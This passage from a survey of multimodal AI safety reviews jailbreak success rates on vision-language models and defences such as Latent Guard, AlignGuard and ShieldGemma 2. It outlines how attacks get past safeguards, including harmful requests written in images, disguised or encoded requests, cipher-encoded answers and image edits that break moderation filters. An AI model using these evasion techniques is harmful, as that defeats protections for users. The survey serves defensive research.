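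Jia and colleagues tested more capable models and used a stricter definition of success. An answer had to be harmful, do what the attacker asked and contain a reasonable amount of detail. FigStep succeeded 4.2% of the time on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On five open models, the rate was between 28% and 51%. The attack from MM-SafetyBench reached 5.1% on GPT-5 and 2.9% on Claude Sonnet 4, but 31.4% on Doubao-Seed, a closed model from ByteDance. These numbers are not comparable with the 72% for LLaVA-1.5, because the questions and scoring differ, but they suggest that some developers have largely dealt with attacks that use plain writing in pictures.

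More elaborate attacks did better. One called MML, which disguises the request so that the model has to decode it, succeeded 15.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 50.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It almost never worked on DeepSeek-VL2, an open model, probably because the model could not decode the request. Its answers scored only 1.2 out of 5 for following the request.

Testing whether safety is still weaker for images than for text requires results for both on the same models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of safe answers for each on five models.

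| Model | Standard tests, text | Standard tests, images and text | Under attack, text | Under attack, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 54.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 82.5 | 41.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 78.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 31.4 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 68.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 |

All five models were safer under attack when the input included images. On the standard tests, only Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao 1.8 did clearly worse with images. The text and image tests used different questions and attacks, so this doesn't prove that images have become the safer input. Ma, Wang and colleagues also removed easy questions from three of the five standard text tests but did not do this for images. Weak image attacks could produce the same pattern as strong image safety. But the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule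 that models are less safe with images than with text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the most recent evidence from a developer, reports that GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol to disallowed requests that combine text and images. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison shows progress between the two models, but not how either would do against the best attacks in ATLAS. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models in *MME-Safety* and still regard inputs that combine media as an easy way past safeguards designed for one medium.

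## Defences and the problems the surveys leave open

Developers can try to stop harmful output by checking or changing the prompt, working on the model's internal representations, training the model differently, or checking what it produces. Commercial systems often combine several of these. DALL·E 3, for example, uses a word blocklist, a language model that processes prompts and a classifier for images, as Runtao Liu, Khakzar and colleagues note in *Latent Guard* (2024).

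### Checking and changing the prompt

A blocklist rejects prompts that contain particular words. It costs almost nothing, but users can reword their requests.

Some developers also measure perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

One defence flags prompts with high perplexity, a measure that rises as the model assigns lower probability to the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Attack prompts from automated search are often nonsense and score far higher. Gu describes newer attacks that avoid this check by producing natural-sounding text. The check would also miss a harmful request written in a picture, because the typed question that accompanies it is ordinary.

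Another option is to add safety instructions to the prompt. Xin Liu and colleagues report that, in one experiment, detailed system prompts made LLaVA-1.5 somewhat safer. Safety prompts need no training, but according to *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), they often make models refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

### Checking and steering internal representations

Latent Guard, which Gu co-authored, is a blocklist that compares meanings instead of words. It uses the text encoder that an image generator already has. A small added network turns each blocked concept c into a vector h(c), and turns the prompt p into a vector h(p, c) that emphasises the words most relevant to c. The system allows the prompt only if

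D(h(c), h(p, c)) ≥ γ for every blocked concept c

where D is the cosine distance between the vectors and γ is a threshold. If "cake" were a blocked concept, a prompt for a frosted birthday dessert should fall below the threshold without containing the word.

To train the network, the team had a language model write a harmful prompt for each concept and then a nearly identical harmless one, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Training moves the harmful prompt's vector towards its concept and the harmless one's away from it. The dataset covers 723 concepts, 145 of which the team held back for testing. About half the test prompts were harmful, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on the 145 unseen concepts.

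| Method | Concept named | Synonym used | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | 89.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Language model as judge | 74.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Latent Guard | 86.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |

The blocklist stopped working once the wording changed, while Latent Guard lost only a few points. The language model did better on adversarial wording but took 0.38 seconds per prompt, compared with about a thousandth of a second for Latent Guard with 578 concepts. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would perform as judges.

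Latent Guard has two weaknesses. First, it depends on someone listing the right concepts. When the team removed half the list, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing set of prompts, fell from 79.4% to 60.0%. Second, the adversarial prompts were computed to fool the text encoder, not Latent Guard itself, so an attacker who could study the added network might do better.

A more basic problem in Gu's survey is that innocent prompts can produce harmful images. Stable Diffusion can produce a nude image from the prompt "a gorgeous woman", and Gu warns that checks on text embeddings are not always effective for similar reasons. The bleach bottle labelled "lemonade" from the previous section is also difficult, because neither part of the prompt is a harmful concept.

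Other defences change the representations instead of checking them. Xuannan Liu and colleagues describe InferAligner, which finds a direction associated with harm by computing the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. When a gate detects a harmful request, InferAligner uses this direction to shift the activations. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model but needs access to its internals.

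### Training

Training can make a model safer without adding a check to every request. Xin Liu and colleagues describe DRESS, which trains a multimodal large language model on GPT-4's written criticism of the model's answers. For image generators, Gu considers removing harmful pictures from the training data and retraining from scratch, but notes that this is expensive and may not work completely. It is cheaper to fine-tune a finished model so that it no longer draws certain concepts, which is often called unlearning. Gu cites studies showing that popular unlearning methods leave some of the harmful concepts in the model.

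Safety training is also slow to update, and *Safety Context Injection* (2026) warns that it may not keep up with new jailbreaks. Later fine-tuning can undo it, as with Llama 2 in the previous section.

*AlignGuard* (Runtao Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), originally called SafetyDPO, applies preference training to image generators. Gu is again a co-author. For each harmful prompt, a language model writes a similar safe prompt, and the image generator makes a picture from each. Training teaches the generator to prefer the safe picture even when given the harmful prompt.

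The loss uses the noise-prediction error from the first section. Let a be the change in that error on the safe picture, compared with the original model, and b the change on the harmful picture. The loss is

−log σ(β · (b − a))

where β is a weight. At the start a and b are both zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 20, the error on the safe picture falls by 0.02 and the error on the harmful one rises by 0.03 (invented numbers). Then β · (b − a) is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The model has become better at drawing the safe picture and worse at drawing the harmful one. A second term applies the same preference to the safe prompt, so that the model still follows ordinary requests.

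The team trained a separate small set of weight changes for each of seven categories, such as violence and hate. To merge the seven sets, they ran 100 harmful prompts through them and kept the version of each neuron that most often had the strongest response. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe image. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

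| Model | Team's own test prompts | I2P prompts | Unsafe Diffusion prompts | FID on safe captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51 | 36 | 52 | 69.8 |
| With ESD-u, an unlearning method | 22 | 25 | 21 | 73.0 |
| With AlignGuard | 7 | 11 | 16 | 71.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 49 | 31 | 47 | 68.9 |
| With AlignGuard | 9 | 8 | 11 | 75.2 |

AlignGuard also resisted four methods for writing attack prompts that look innocent. The most effective method, Ring-A-Bell, produced unsafe images 67% of the time on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43% with ESD-u and 12% with AlignGuard. On one graphics processor, training took about two hours per category for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (roughly 14 hours in total) and about 18 hours per category for the XL model (roughly 126 hours in total).

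These are large improvements, but the comparison somewhat favours AlignGuard. The older methods failed when given all 723 concepts, so the team gave them only the seven category names. Image quality barely changed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell noticeably on the XL model. The unsafe-image rates come from two automatic classifiers, NudeNet and Q16. Q16 did poorly on images whose harm depends on the text in them, as the previous section described, so the true rates could be higher.

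The team also tested what the model should draw instead of a harmful picture. When they trained it to produce a black image, the nearest equivalent of a refusal, 21% of outputs were still unsafe. The rate was 16% when they trained it to draw the harmful picture with a warning sign over it, and 7% when they trained it to draw a matching safe picture. This suggests that image generators learn better from a close alternative than from a refusal. However, the user may then get a picture that leaves out part of the request, with no notice of the omission.

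### Checking the output

An output filter works however the attacker got the answer, but Gu notes that it is only as good as its detector.

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced ECSO, a defence in which the model answers and then judges whether its answer is safe. If it isn't, the model describes the image in words and answers again from the description alone, which lets its safety training on text take effect. Flagged answers require extra steps, and the description may leave out important details.

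*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes an image filter with 4 billion parameters that Google has released for other developers to use. The filter checks uploaded or generated images for sexual content, violence and dangerous content. It takes a written policy and an image as input and produces a score, so developers can choose their own threshold. On the team's own test, precision (the share of flagged images that broke the policy) and recall (the share of violating images that the filter flagged) were as follows, in per cent.

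| Policy | ShieldGemma 2, precision | ShieldGemma 2, recall | GPT-4o mini, precision | GPT-4o mini, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 87.6 | 89.7 | 68.3 | 97.7 |
| Dangerous content | 95.6 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 99.0 |
| Violence | 80.3 | 90.4 | 40.2 | 100.0 |

GPT-4o mini missed almost no violations because it flagged far too many images. ShieldGemma 2 is more balanced, but when violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked images are harmless. On an outside dataset, it wrongly flagged 4.1% of the images that didn't break the violence policy. If 100 of 10,000 uploaded images were violent, the filter would catch about 90 of them and block about 406 harmless ones at these rates. Ordinary photographs would probably cause fewer false alarms, because many of the harmless images in that dataset were borderline.

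The ShieldGemma Team says combinations of picture and writing are outside the filter's scope, so the filter is not designed to catch the bleach bottle. It also doesn't process conversations that mix text and images. Attackers may be able to get past such filters easily, since *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple changes to an image break modern AI moderation.

### Can filters reliably detect harmful output?

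Gu reports an open debate over whether harmful text can be detected reliably. Many researchers are trying to build better detectors, and one method asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that filtering text by its meaning has a limit that better detectors can't remove, because language models follow instructions and can behave like programs. For example, a user could ask the cooking assistant to write a cake recipe in a cipher. The filter would receive scrambled letters, which the user could then decode.

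This is a strong argument that no filter can catch everything, but a weaker one against using filters at all, since many harmful answers are in plain language. A developer could also block any answer the filter can't read, though this would stop some harmless code and puzzles. The argument seems less serious for pictures, because a harmful picture usually has to be recognisable to the viewer.

Gu doesn't take a side, but the first open problem in the survey is to build detectors that are efficient, withstand adversarial inputs and recognise new kinds of harm. This makes sense even if Glukhov and colleagues are right, because an imperfect filter can still prevent a lot of harm.

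### Open problem: reliable evaluation

Xin Liu and colleagues complain that each safety benchmark covers only part of the subject and that researchers test their attacks on different data without comparing them with others' attacks. They recommend strong language models as judges but warn that the judging instructions need careful design. Xuannan Liu and colleagues complain that researchers usually test defences against only a few attacks. They also want automatic detectors to cover hate speech, misinformation and cybercrime as well as violence and pornography. Ma and colleagues argue in *Safety at Scale* that attack success rates are not enough and that fixed tests create a false sense of security.

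Comparisons have improved since then. Jia and colleagues ran several attacks on the same models with the same scoring. The ATLAS competition let people adapt their attacks to the models, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow.

Researchers still don't share a definition of harm, and this can change test results considerably. The ShieldGemma Team tested an older filter, LlavaGuard, on the same sexual-content images under two written policies. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63.0% with LlavaGuard's original policy and 80.0% with Google's. The labels followed Google's policy, so part of the lower score reflects disagreement about what to prohibit rather than failure to recognise it.

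### Open problem: safety against usefulness

A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so defences have to balance safety against usefulness. Xin Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models mistake safe questions for malicious ones, and they argue that the right balance depends on the application. Xuannan Liu and colleagues want stricter defences in finance and healthcare and looser ones for creative work. They also warn that removing many concepts from an image generator can make all its pictures worse. Gu worries that alignment methods assume fixed values, while ethical standards change and the same person can mean different things by the same instruction. Gu also wants users to have more control over what models generate.

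*ETA* (2024), which checks and corrects a model's answers while the model is running, showed a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A safe opening phrase alone wasn't enough, because the model often continued with "However" and then gave harmful content.

Gu co-authored a 2025 paper, *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image*, which presents a method meant to reduce both over-refusal and harmful answers. The method computes an image from harmful and harmless examples and gives it to the model with the user's request. The image resembles an adversarial perturbation but is used for protection. The model's weights stay the same, so a developer could use different images for different sets of values. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness. Developers might need to compute a new image for each model, since perturbations transferred poorly between models in Chen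 and colleagues' tests.

AlignGuard shows that researchers can train a model against hundreds of harmful concepts with a fairly small loss of quality. But its quality test used ordinary captions, so it didn't measure whether the model also avoids harmless scenes that resemble harmful ones. Runtao Liu and colleagues give the example of a knife, which is harmless in a kitchen but harmful in a scene of harassment.

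*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses preference training to adapt safety to individual users. The human annotators who checked its data agreed closely on categories such as violence, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement). That is encouraging for labelling, but people who agree that a picture is violent may still disagree about who should be allowed to see it.

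### Open problem: why attacks work and how to train against them

Xin Liu and colleagues say that the field lacks a deep analysis of why attacks succeed, including how a model's architecture and its training on images affect safety. They also ask how many safety examples developers should include in that training and in what order, and whether reinforcement learning from human feedback would work as well for images as it has for text.

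Some of these problems have partial answers. *ETA* attributes much of the problem to the continuous nature of image features, which also makes perturbations easy to compute. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* replaced the reference answers in a 3,000-example safety dataset with answers from ECSO. A model trained on the new answers was safer on part of MM-SafetyBench than one trained on the original, human-verified answers, so safety data may not need much human labour.

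Newer training methods also teach models to look for danger in the image itself. In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026), a model trained with feedback from another AI system learned to zoom in on hazards. Before training, it advised against using a bottle but didn't identify the hydrogen peroxide inside. Afterwards, it named the hazards and explained the risks. These examples concern everyday dangers, so they don't show that the model would resist a jailbreak.

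According to Gu's survey, preference training for image generators had concentrated on quality and largely overlooked toxicity. AlignGuard is a direct response to that gap. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) also describes Focus-N-Fix, which changes how a model draws the problematic part of a picture but not the rest.

Xuannan Liu and colleagues doubt that any one kind of defence will be enough, and call for hybrid systems that are easier to understand. *Safety Context Injection*, one example of a hybrid, blocks clearly dangerous requests and passes the others to the model with added safety information. Developers can update the parts that do this without retraining the model.

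### Open problem: video, audio and systems that act

Xuannan Liu and colleagues consider video and audio underexplored. Harm in a video can depend on the order of the frames, and speech carries meaning in its sound as well as its words. They also worry about models that produce several media at once, because a false story may be more convincing with matching pictures and narration. Their table of defences, from late 2024, has only one entry for video and none for audio. ShieldGemma 2, released the following year, still judges single images.

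Gu is more concerned about embodied AI, in which a generative model controls a machine with sensors and moving parts. An attacker could target the machine's perception, decision-making or movement, and a mistake could injure someone. Gu also calls for studies of risks in areas such as cybersecurity and urban planning. Gu's later papers on agents don't settle how to protect embodied AI.
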